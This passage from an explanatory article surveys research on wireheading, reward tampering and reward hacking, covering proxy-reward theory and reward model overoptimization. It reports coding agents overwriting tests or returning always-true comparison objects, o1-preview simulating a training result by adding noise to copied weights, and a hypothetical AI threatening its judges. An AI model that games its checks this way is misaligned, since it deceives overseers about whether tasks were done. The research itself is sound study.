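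Retellings of the rat experiments often exaggerate the effect. Everitt and colleagues write that the rats forgot to eat and sleep, but Olds describes a rat that pressed the pedal more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and went back to pressing. The effect also depended on where the electrode was placed. One rat with an electrode in the septal area pressed 1,000 times an hour when it had the pedal for an hour a day, but only 1,000 times in total when it had the pedal all day. The Conversation's *Drugs, robots and the pursuit of pleasure* says that no rats died in the original experiments, although a 1971 study reported that rats starved themselves. Neuroscientists have since suggested that the stimulation caused craving without enjoyment.

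The novelist Larry Niven coined "wirehead" in a 1969 story, "Death by Ecstasy", and writers on AI later adopted it. AISafety.info's *What is wireheading* defines it as directly stimulating an agent's reward mechanism instead of achieving the agent's goals in the world. The analogy with the rats is loose in one respect. Experimenters implanted the wire and the rats only learned to use it, whereas an AI that overwrites a results file has created its own way to get the reward.

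### Raising the air pressure

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, used a series of cases to test what counts as wireheading in *Defining AI wireheading* (2019). In these cases, an AI that controls the weather is rewarded for raising air pressure. The table lists ways the AI might get a high score, whether Armstrong considers each one wireheading, and the form of reward hacking involved.

| What the AI does | Wireheading, for Armstrong? | Form of reward hacking |
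|---|---|---|
| Rewrites its own reward counter | Yes | Altered record |
| Alters the wire leading into the counter | Yes | Altered record |
| Threatens the people who decide what goes on the wire | Yes | Altered record, through a human judge |
| Seizes the world's barometers and sets them to read high | Yes | False inputs |
| Builds a small dome around each barometer and pumps in air | Yes | False inputs |
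| Fills the atmosphere with carbon dioxide | No | Specification gaming |

Armstrong concludes that an agent wireheads if, instead of pursuing its designers' goal, it manipulates a narrow channel that is meant to measure the goal, and the channel then fails to measure it. A channel is narrow if it is much smaller than what it measures. A barometer is tiny compared with the atmosphere, so an AI that controls the air around barometers is wireheading, but one that fills the whole atmosphere with gas is not, because it is acting on the same scale as the goal.

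In the carbon dioxide case, the barometers are right and the pressure really has risen. The fault is in the objective, since the designers wanted people to enjoy better weather. If they had wanted to thicken the air of a lifeless planet with any gas, the same action would have been a success. Armstrong accepts that wireheading, too, is "in the eye of the beholder". An AI whose owners only want the highest number on a scoreboard cannot wirehead by raising that number.

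The domes are the difficult case because each barometer correctly measures the pressure of the air around it, but its reading no longer indicates the pressure of the wider atmosphere. With 10,000 barometers spread evenly over the Earth, domes one kilometre across would cover about 0.0015% of its surface, and domes 100 kilometres across about 15%. If the domes kept growing, they would eventually merge into a single dome around the planet. Armstrong would no longer call that wireheading, because the AI would have raised the air pressure everywhere. The barometer readings can be the same throughout, and no particular dome size marks the point where tampering becomes doing the task.

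A commenter on the post objects that an AI would never build medium-sized domes, because no reasonably simple objective would make them the best choice. An AI that cares about barometer readings would build the small domes, and one that cares about the atmosphere would build the big one. The commenter may well be right about an ideal optimizer, but that leaves open how to classify a dome 100 kilometres across. Such a dome could also be the easiest way to score well under a grader that averaged the pressure over each city and its surroundings.

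The definition by Everitt and colleagues still depends on human judgement. They would ask whether the domes push the relationship between barometers and atmosphere outside its intended range, and somebody has to choose that range. They acknowledge that identifying altered rules depends on a similar judgement. In their grid, the tiles that hold the parameters are a reward function only because the designers interpret them as one. A standard description of the grid in terms of states, actions and rewards would not show whether the agent had tampered with anything or just walked over some tiles.

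Armstrong's notion of narrowness also depends on how rich the agent's world is. He doubts that the circling boat was wireheading, because hitting targets was a large part of Coast Runners. If an agent in SimCity, a game about running a whole city, got a high score by going round in circles, he would be more willing to call it wireheading.

Coding agents produce border cases too. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* mentions a trick in which an agent's program returns an object with its own comparison method, which always gives "true". Any test that compares the object with the correct answer will then pass. The agent hasn't edited the test file, but its code now controls the comparison that the grading rule relies on. If the designers assumed that the comparison would be accurate, the agent has made that assumption false, which is tampering as Everitt and colleagues define it.

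### Conflicting usages

The researchers who use these terms most do not agree on how they fit together, and some of the terms overlap even under one group's definitions. Everitt and colleagues, citing a 2016 paper by Amodei and others, use "reward hacking" to cover unintended reward obtained for any reason. They say that reward tampering excludes the gaming of a reward function, but later in the same paper they call input tampering "a specific variety of gaming", because it gives false inputs to a reward function that is itself intact. Krakovna and colleagues, who include several members of the same group, list avoiding reward tampering among the challenges in overcoming specification gaming, which makes tampering part of gaming.

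Majha and colleagues treat wireheading and specification gaming as separate, and conjecture that together they cover every way an agent's goals can conflict with its designers'. Armstrong holds that every case of wireheading is a case of Goodhart's law, but not the reverse. A school that drills its pupils for a test is an example of Goodhart's law but not of wireheading, because it raises scores by teaching and has not taken control of a narrow measurement channel. The Conversation uses wireheading, reward hacking and specification gaming as synonyms. Its example is a kitchen robot that is rewarded for using cleaning fluid and pours the fluid down the sink. On the stricter definitions this is specification gaming, because the meter is accurate and the robot has not touched it.

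A commenter on Armstrong's post proposes the least problematic classification, in which reward hacking is the general category. It covers both exploiting a flaw in the process that computes the reward and modifying that process, which is tampering. The commenter then divides tampering by whether the agent modified the reward function, the observations or the user's preferences. With these labels, the reader at least knows which part of the grader to inspect.

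Language models have led to a separate disagreement over whether "reward hacking" refers to the training reward or to a task set in a prompt. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes misspecified-reward exploitation from task gaming. In misspecified-reward exploitation, training reinforces behaviour that earns a high training reward, although the developers would not have wanted to reward it. In task gaming, a model cheats on a task it was given in a prompt. For example, METR asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a training script run faster without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, the model had the script copy a reference model and add random noise to its weights, which simulated the result of training.

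Task gaming can be visible in a single transcript, but misspecified-reward exploitation cannot, because it depends on how the reward that trained the model differs from the one its developers wanted. The two often occur together, as when a coding agent overwrites its tests during training and is rewarded for it, but either can occur alone. A reward model might give higher scores for the word "genuinely" than anyone intended, and a model trained on it would overuse the word without cheating on any task. Conversely, the essay suggests that training with accurate rewards might make a model persistent, and that this persistence might lead it to cheat when a task is too hard. Cheating by a deployed model therefore does not prove that its training rewarded cheating. The essay would reserve "reward hacking" for misspecified-reward exploitation, but most reports of cheating by language models use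 the term for both.

### What a better rule can repair

Another commenter on Armstrong's post asks why we should separate wireheading from other reward hacking when both have the same remedy, a reward function that matches the real goal. This is right for specification gaming. Krakovna and colleagues fix the Lego task by adding conditions to the reward formula. The top face of the red block must be above its bottom face, and the bottom face must line up with the top of the blue block, so the agent gets no reward for flipping the red block.

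Like the perfect grading rule for the login page, improvements of this kind do not protect the rule or the record from tampering. Even a rule that penalized tampering would stop working once the agent replaced it, a point Everitt and colleagues make about the most detailed reward functions. Their designs against tampering, in turn, do not solve the problem of specifying a good reward function.

False inputs fall in between, which may be why Everitt and colleagues classify them in two ways. In one of their grids, the agent can stick pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, and a rule that counts the diamonds in view will reward it for the pictures. A rule with access to the agent's whole history of actions and observations could avoid this by rewarding the agent only if it took one step up, took one step to the right and stopped, which is the intended solution in that grid. So a better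 rule can stop input tampering in principle, provided that some fixed policy reliably does the task. But a rule this specific already contains the solution, and Everitt and colleagues concede that programming the behaviour directly would usually be easier.

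## When a proxy reward can be optimized safely

The extra conditions in the Lego formula stopped the robot arm from flipping the block, but the formula still differed from the designers' true reward. Most proxies stay imperfect after every repair. Whether designers can safely optimize an imperfect proxy depends on what they count as safe. Researchers have proposed two standards, one very strict and one looser.

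### The strict standard

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy unhackable if no change of policy raises its expected return while lowering the expected true return. More exactly, a proxy and a true reward are hackable on a set of policies $\Pi$ if $\Pi$ contains two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

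If $\Pi$ contains no two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders, the two rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may still give the same return to two policies that differ in true return. The definition compares every pair of policies in $\Pi$, even those that training is unlikely to produce, because Skalse and colleagues assume nothing about the path that training takes.

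Some rewards meet this standard but are uninteresting. A trivial reward gives every policy the same return, so it provides no guidance. An equivalent reward ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. Doubling the true reward can produce one, as can adding a potential-based shaping reward to it. The interesting case is a proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent, such as a simpler formula that leaves something out.

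Some proxies are unhackable in simple settings. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three rooms: an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any set of rooms with a higher proxy score is worth at least as much. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (worth 1) above cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (worth 2). Roughly, designers can leave out details if together they matter less than any single detail that is kept.

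But the proxy for the attic and bedroom stops being safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose it cleans only the attic, on a random half of days. It then scores 0.5 per day, and its work is worth 0.5. If it cleans only the kitchen, every day, it scores 0, but its work is worth 1. Switching from cleaning the kitchen every day to cleaning the attic half the time would raise the robot's score and do less good.

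### Why small changes expose every difference

Skalse and colleagues prove that, in every environment with finitely many states and actions, if a set of policies contains an open set, then any two rewards that are non-trivial and unhackable on that set are equivalent. A set of policies contains an open set if it includes some policy and every other policy whose action probabilities are only slightly different. The set of all policies contains an open set.

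The reason is that expected return is linear in how often the agent visits each state and takes each action there:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\, F^{\pi}(s,a)$$

Here $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected number of times that policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits discounted. Changing the policy affects the return only by changing these visit counts.

Suppose a robot divides a fixed number of visits among three rooms. Each visit to the attic removes two units of dust, each visit to the bedroom removes one, and the kitchen is already clean. The proxy gives one point for each attic visit and ignores the other rooms. The table shows what happens if the robot replaces three bedroom visits with one to the attic and two to the kitchen.

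| Room | True reward per visit | Proxy reward per visit | Change in visits | Change in true return | Change in proxy return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attic | 2 | 1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Bedroom | 1 | 0 | −3 | −3 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 0 | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | | 0 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a change raises the proxy return by 1 and lowers the true return by 1. Because return is linear, a hundredth of this change raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.01. A small enough version of the change therefore fits inside any open set of policies.

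The argument works for any two non-trivial rewards. Each reward divides the possible small changes in visits into those that raise its return and those that lower it, with a flat boundary between them. If two rewards have different boundaries, some change raises one return and lowers the other. If they have the same boundary, either every change that raises one return also raises the other, which makes the rewards equivalent, or every change that raises one lowers the other, which makes them hackable.

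The theorem still applies when bad policies are excluded, leaving only those whose return is within some margin of the best, however small the margin. It also applies to the set of policies that nearly always choose the same action in a given state. Both sets contain policies that can be changed slightly in any direction without leaving the set.

Skalse and colleagues caution against assuming that a reward for a narrow task will not conflict with the other things people value. If a household robot is rewarded only for clean floors, and that reward is a proxy for everything people value, the theorem implies that the reward is hackable.

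The theorem does not strictly cover language models. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts to continue, so training cannot vary its response to each text independently, and the policies it can reach contain no open set. But the reasoning about directions also applies to changes in the model's parameters. If some small parameter change within the range training can reach raises the proxy and lowers the true return, the proxy is hackable for that model too.

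### Safe proxies for finite sets of policies

The theorem depends on small changes, which a finite set of policies may not allow. If the environment has finitely many states and actions, the policies that never act at random are a finite set. Skalse and colleagues claimed that, for any true reward, every finite set with at least two different visit counts has a proxy that is unhackable, non-trivial and not equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, which Skalse and colleagues needed in their proof but left out of their statement.

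A set of two policies, A and B, shows why. If the true reward ranks A above B, there are only three kinds of proxy: one that ranks A above B is equivalent, one that ranks B above A is hackable, and one that ties them is trivial. A longer line of policies allows only the same three kinds. For example, if three policies visit the attic, bedroom and kitchen (10, 10, 10), (11, 7, 12) and (12, 4, 14) times, each step along the line changes the visit counts by the same amounts, so any non-trivial reward must rank the policies in that order or in reverse. If the set also includes a policy off the line, a reward can tie two policies and still rank another above or below them.

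The proof gradually turns the true reward into its negative, along a path that avoids trivial rewards. When two policies that had different returns under the true reward first become tied, no ranking has reversed yet, so the reward at that point is an unhackable proxy.

This result is of limited use to designers because the proxy it guarantees may differ from the true reward only by treating one pair of policies as equal, and constructing it this way requires the true reward. There may also be little room to simplify further. In an example with two states, two actions and four policies, Skalse and colleagues found that a reward could treat two of the policies as equal, but could not do so for three without becoming trivial.

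### Learned models of the world

An agent can have exactly the right reward and still optimize a proxy. Many agents plan with a world model, a learned predictor of the state each action leads to, and maximize the return they would receive if its predictions were correct. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calls a world model exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another under the model but a lower return in the real environment. On any set of policies that contains an open set, a non-trivial world model is exploitable unless it ranks all the policies correctly.

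The proof by Skalse and colleagues does not apply to world models, because return is not linear in the predicted probabilities. Changing one probability can affect how often the agent reaches many later states. The newer proof compares the direction of policy change that raises the real return fastest with the one that raises the predicted return fastest. Unless these directions match, some small change raises the predicted return and lowers the real one. If they match throughout an open set, the two returns must rank every policy in the same order, because both are ratios of polynomials in the action probabilities, and the behavior of such functions on an open set constrains their behavior everywhere.

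For finite sets of policies, the paper finds no guarantee that a safe but imperfect world model exists. Its counterexample has two states, two actions and three policies. Every possible world model ranks these policies in the same order, so none counts as safe. The paper says exploitation persists in finite sets, but the counterexample doesn't support this, because none of its world models is exploitable.

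The paper also works out how far ahead an agent can plan before a faulty world model causes a large mistake. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let $\delta$ be the largest amount of probability that the world model puts on the wrong next states after any action. A disagreement counts only if the two policies differ by more than $\varepsilon$ in both real and predicted return, in opposite directions. No such disagreement is possible if the effective planning horizon, $1/(1-\gamma)$, is at most

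$$H(\varepsilon, \delta) = \frac{(1+\varepsilon) + \sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2 + 4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon = 1$, this safe horizon is 11 steps. A model with a hundredth of the error extends it only to 101 steps.

The construction that shows this limit is exact works like a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks. One way of running it is safe, and the other has a 1% chance per step of breaking it permanently. If the world model swaps the two, the agent chooses the risky one. Its expected return is then about 9.2 instead of 10 with $\gamma = 0.9$, and about 50 instead of 100 with $\gamma = 0.99$, although the world model's predictions are no worse in the second case.

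### A standard based on correlation

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider unhackability too restrictive. They argue that designers choose a proxy because it tracks the true reward over the behaviour they have in mind. Their definition represents this behaviour by a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, $r$, with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy $\pi$ that maximizes it does worse than the base policy in true return:

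$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}) \quad \text{for some} \quad \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$$

The definition was tested in five simulated environments, including a road network where a few self-driving cars influence the traffic around them. The true reward was the negative of all vehicles' total commute time, and the proxy was average speed. Under ordinary driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. Cars trained on the proxy blocked the on-ramps, which kept motorway traffic moving fast but left other drivers stuck. The median total commute time was about 25 times that of the base policy. In all five environments, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but optimizing the proxy without restraint gave a worse result than the base policy.

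The three-room proxy is hackable by the strict standard but safe by this one. If the base policy visits each room equally often, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is about 0.87, and the true reward averages 1 per visit. A robot that maximizes the proxy spends all its time in the attic, where the true reward is 2 per visit, the highest any policy can achieve. The harmful change in the table is still possible, but it leads away from the policy that maximizes the proxy.

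Unlike the strict standard, the looser one allows the true return to rise during training and then fall a long way, as long as it ends above that of the base policy. A proxy can also pass by leading to results only slightly better than those of a poor base policy. The definition of a proxy allows any amount of disagreement between the proxy and true rewards in places the base policy never visits. If the house had a cellar that the base policy never entered, with a proxy reward of 10 and a true reward of −10, the correlation would still be 0.87, but a robot that maximized the proxy would move into the cellar. That proxy is hackable even by the looser standard, so a high correlation is evidence of safety only if the agent stays near the behaviour that produced it.

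Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that makes this condition precise. Let $\Delta_{\text{true}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ be the optimized policy's gains over the base policy, scaled so that returns are averages per step, and let $\sigma_{\text{true}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{proxy}}$ be the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. Then

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_{\text{true}}} \geq \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

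where $\chi^2$ measures how far the optimized policy's visits have moved from those of the base policy. It is 0 if the visits are the same and grows quickly if the optimized policy often goes where the base policy seldom went. The bound applies only if the optimized policy never goes anywhere that the base policy never went, which rules out the cellar.

For the robot that switches from visiting every room equally to visiting only the attic, $\chi^2$ is 2. The bound guarantees a gain in true reward of at least 0.67 per visit, and the actual gain is 1. If the same gain in the proxy came with a $\chi^2$ above 8, the bound would not guarantee any improvement. The true return might still rise, but the correlation would no longer be enough to rule out a fall.

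### From a possible loss to an actual one

A proxy that is hackable by the strict standard need not lead to serious hacking. The theorem shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it or how harmful it would be. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking" and call their definition "arguably too strict". The definition counts any policy with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence against the proxy. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable if some policy would solve climate change but leave the dishes dirty, even though a robot training to wash dishes is very unlikely to find that policy.

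"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" concludes that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized". This goes further than its theorem, which shows only that designers can't guarantee safety without limiting the available policies or the optimization. An earlier study by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found that optimizing hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

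In the three-room example, if every direction of change in the visits were equally likely, five out of six changes that raised the proxy would also raise the true return. The change that raises the proxy fastest for its size moves one visit from the bedroom and one from the kitchen to the attic, which raises the true return by 3. An optimizer that followed the steepest increase in the proxy would therefore do well here, even though the proxy is hackable.

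In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) argue that correcting a proxy reward for only a few transitions between states may be enough to restore the best performance, even if the original proxy led to very poor policies. The corrected proxy could still be hackable by the strict standard, since it could differ from the true reward on other transitions.

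Optimizing a proxy reward is sometimes safe only up to a certain point. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies systems in which one setting controls how strongly they optimize a proxy. Under fairly general conditions, the true reward either moves in one direction as this setting increases or changes direction exactly once. The paper defines the hacking threshold as the point where further optimization starts to lower the true reward. Experiments with learned graders often show such a peak. The paper's theorem also allows cases in which the true reward never stops rising, despite its name, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking".

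Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when training itself makes the harmful change. They study a verifier, an automatic grader that accepts or rejects each answer. Theirs accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let $p$ be the probability that the verifier accepts an answer, and $q$ the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The proxy return is $p$, and the true return is the probability of a correct answer, $p(1-q)$. In an idealized form of training that follows the exact gradient in continuous time, the proxy rises while correctness falls if and only if at some moment

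$$p\,\dot{q} > (1-q)\,\dot{p}$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the correctness lost as accepted answers shift towards hacks, and the right side is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers. If acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the share of hacks rises from 30% to 50%, correctness falls from 35% to 30%.

In simulations where an agent saw a situation, took one action and received a reward, the outcome depended heavily on the share of accepted answers that were hacks at the start. When that share was 10%, correctness rose along with the reward. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell throughout.

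Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B, to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt contained a hint with the correct last two digits but wrong digits before them, so the model could pass by copying the hint. After 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers had made cheating easy by first training the model on as many hacks as correct answers. The experiment therefore shows how severe hacking can become when a cheat is simple and familiar, but it doesn't show how often developers should expect such hacking.

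Moya and colleagues prove that if all feedback comes from the verifier, the training record of prompts, answers and scores has the same probability distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or include hacks. Developers therefore could not have relied on that record to detect hacks.

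## What happens when a learned grader is optimized hard

Moya and colleagues made cheating easy by putting a faulty hint in every prompt, but a reward model has errors even when nobody plants them. It learns from a limited number of judgements, and its errors may look small when developers check it on ordinary answers. Training then pushes the model being trained against it towards the answers it scores highest. An answer can get a top score because it is good or because the reward model scores it too highly, and the second reason matters more as optimization gets stronger.

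### The optimizer's curse

Even a grader whose errors average out to zero tends to overrate the option it ranks highest. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed. In their illustration, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are each worth 0, and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten such options the highest estimate would average about 1.5, and with a thousand about 3.2.

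The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the three true values lie one standard deviation apart, the option with the highest estimate is the best one 73% of the time, and its estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. At three standard deviations apart, the average overstatement falls to 0.07. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction. A simulation error in the original paper had put the 0.54 figure at 0.22.

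Smith and Winkler's remedy is to adjust each estimate using Bayesian methods, which take account of how large the true values usually are. Write the grader's score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true value and $X$ is the error. If both are normal, independent and average 0, the expected true value of an option with score $u$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{\sigma_V^2}{\sigma_V^2 + \sigma_X^2}\, u$$

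where $\sigma_V^2$ and $\sigma_X^2$ are the variances of the true value and the error. If the variances are equal, a score of 3 means an expected true value of 1.5. This removes the disappointment, but it doesn't change which option comes first. It also means that a higher score is still better news than a lower one, so under these assumptions more optimization never does harm.

Optimizing hard against a learned grader can do harm if the grader is less reliable about some options than others. Suppose one option is worth 1 and the grader scores it exactly, while a thousand others are worth 0 and their scores have noise with a standard deviation of 1. The top score will almost always go to a worthless option. A reward model is in a similar position because it is trained on ordinary answers and is less reliable on unusual ones.

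### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which optimizing a measure can spoil it:

- Regressional: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors.
- Extremal: strong selection leads to places where the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds.
- Causal: intervening to raise the measure breaks the connection that made it informative.
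- Adversarial: an agent with different goals exploits the measure.

The optimizer's curse belongs to the regressional kind. Manheim and Garrabrant say this kind cannot be avoided, while *Embedded Agency* (2019) says it seems the easiest to beat because Bayesian reasoning handles it. These claims are compatible because the Bayesian adjustment corrects the value expected from the chosen option, but the choice still depends partly on noise.

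Answer length shows how the extremal and causal kinds differ. In the extremal example from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), longer answers are always better in the training data. A reward model might therefore learn to always reward length, and a policy trained on it would write answers far longer than is useful. In the causal version, informative answers happen to be long, so length predicts quality, but padding an uninformative answer doesn't make it informative.

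*Embedded Agency* describes extremal effects as especially worrying because they often come with little or no warning. Developers who check a reward model on answers of ordinary length would find that length predicts quality well.

### Gold and proxy reward models

Researchers had often seen reward models fail under optimization, but measuring the failure takes a very large number of human judgements. Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a fixed "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They used it to choose the better answer in each pair, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those choices. They could then optimize against a proxy as hard as they liked and check the gold score at every stage.

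They optimized for the proxy's score in two ways: reinforcement learning, with the score as the reward, and best-of-$n$ sampling, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one with the highest score. Best-of-$n$ sampling changes which answers come out without changing the language model.

To compare different amounts of optimization, they measured how far the optimized policy $\pi$ had moved from the starting policy $\pi_{\text{init}}$. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is

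$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{init}}) = \sum_y \pi(y) \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{init}}(y)}$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $y$ and the logarithm is natural. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is 0. If the new policy always gives an answer that the old one gave one time in a hundred, it is $\log 100$, or about 4.6. Gao and colleagues used the square root of the divergence as their distance, $d$.

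As $d$ grew, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Two formulas fitted the gold score well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The score is defined as 0 at the starting policy. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and differ between the two formulas. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly it then bends downwards. The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then tested it up to $n = 60{,}000$, so the fit beyond $n = 1{,}000$ was a prediction.

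For best-of-$n$ sampling, the divergence follows directly from $n$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ (these values are invented for the example). The formula then gives the following gold scores.

| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL divergence | Distance $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
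| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta = 2$, which takes about 147 samples. Sampling 60,000 answers, about 400 times as many, gives a gold score a third lower. With about 24 million samples, the gold score would be back at 0, no better than taking the first answer. Most of the improvement comes from the first ten samples, so developers who stop early lose little.

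These curves show roughly when, in one experimental setting, optimization starts to make the harmful changes that Skalse and colleagues proved exist. The simplest regressional effect can't explain the fall by itself, because in the formula for $\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u]$ the true value always rises with the score. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal effects, as the proxy is applied to answers increasingly unlike the ones it was trained on.

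Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-$n$ sampling, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Sampling stays close to the starting policy, while each reinforcement learning update builds on the last. A given value of $d$ therefore represents different amounts of optimization under the two methods. At equal proxy scores, the curves looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold peak. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very near the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

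The experiment leaves out an important source of error, which is that human raters can prefer an answer that only appears to do what they want. The gold model's choices were correct by definition. Even a reward model that perfectly predicted the choices of the OpenAI labelers who favoured copied sentences would have rewarded copying.

### Larger graders and more data

Larger proxies did better in these experiments. In the reinforcement learning runs, $\alpha$ hardly changed with the size of the proxy, while $\beta$ shrank smoothly. A smaller $\beta$ makes the gold score peak higher and further from the starting policy. In the worked example, halving $\beta$ to 0.125 doubles the best gold score to 2 and moves the peak to $d = 4$, where the gold score had previously fallen back to 0. But the formula still has a peak for any $\beta$ above 0. Moving the peak to $d = 4$ may be enough in practice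 for best-of-$n$ sampling, since reaching it would take about 24 million answers to one prompt and nobody is likely to sample that many, but reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting policy.

Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Beyond that, more comparisons improved the gold scores. Using four times as many comparisons raised the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't change it.

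Making the policy larger had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same divergence. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes, so this is weak evidence about much more capable policies.

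Developers can also replace the grader as they go, by collecting fresh judgements on the policy's latest answers and training a new reward model. Suppose they cover the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, and that each round behaves like a new start with the same constants. Adding up the rounds gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d + \beta \log k)$$

so retraining adds $\beta d \log k$ to the gold score. Gao and colleagues derived this from their fitted curve without testing it, and they expect it to fail once the rounds become very short.

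In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) measured how slowly additional data helps. They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The peak gain in gold score grew roughly in line with $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. This pattern held for all three proxy sizes, and it also held when the researchers added enough noise to reverse about a third of the labels.

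A simplified model explains the slow growth. Suppose the gold rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a fraction $p$ of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. A set of $M$ comparisons mentions at most $2M$ answers, so it gives information about roughly $2pM$ relevant ones at most. The policy can do no better than pick the best of those, and the expected best of many normal draws grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. A policy limited to a divergence of $K$ faces a similar ceiling from that limit. Together they give

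$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

Once the divergence $K$ exceeds the logarithm of the number of comparisons, further optimization cannot raise the ceiling. To make twice the divergence worthwhile, developers would need to roughly square the number of comparisons, for example from a thousand to a million.

The evidence for slow growth is stronger than the evidence for its exact form. With the smallest proxy and clean labels, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain and $\log M$ explained 99.0%. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted that proxy slightly better. Growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$ fitted far worse in every test. Another limitation is that the experiments involved choosing among or reweighting existing answers instead of training a policy.

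In the same model, an ideal grader would remove the fall. The proofs use such a grader, which scores each answer by its expected gold reward given all the comparisons. Maximizing that score also maximizes the expected gold reward, so optimizing too hard wastes effort but does no damage on average. The curve would level off where those of Gao and colleagues turn down. Real reward models fall short of this ideal because they are too confident about answers they have little evidence about. So far, larger graders and more data have moved the peak, but there is no experimental sign that they remove it.

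The peak also appears without a separate reward model. Some newer methods, called direct alignment algorithms, train the policy directly on the human comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured how often GPT-4 preferred these policies' answers to those in the dataset, and found that the reinforcement learning formula fitted this win rate too. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length in training did not fix the over-optimization and may have made it worse, presumably because the policies could exploit other features too.

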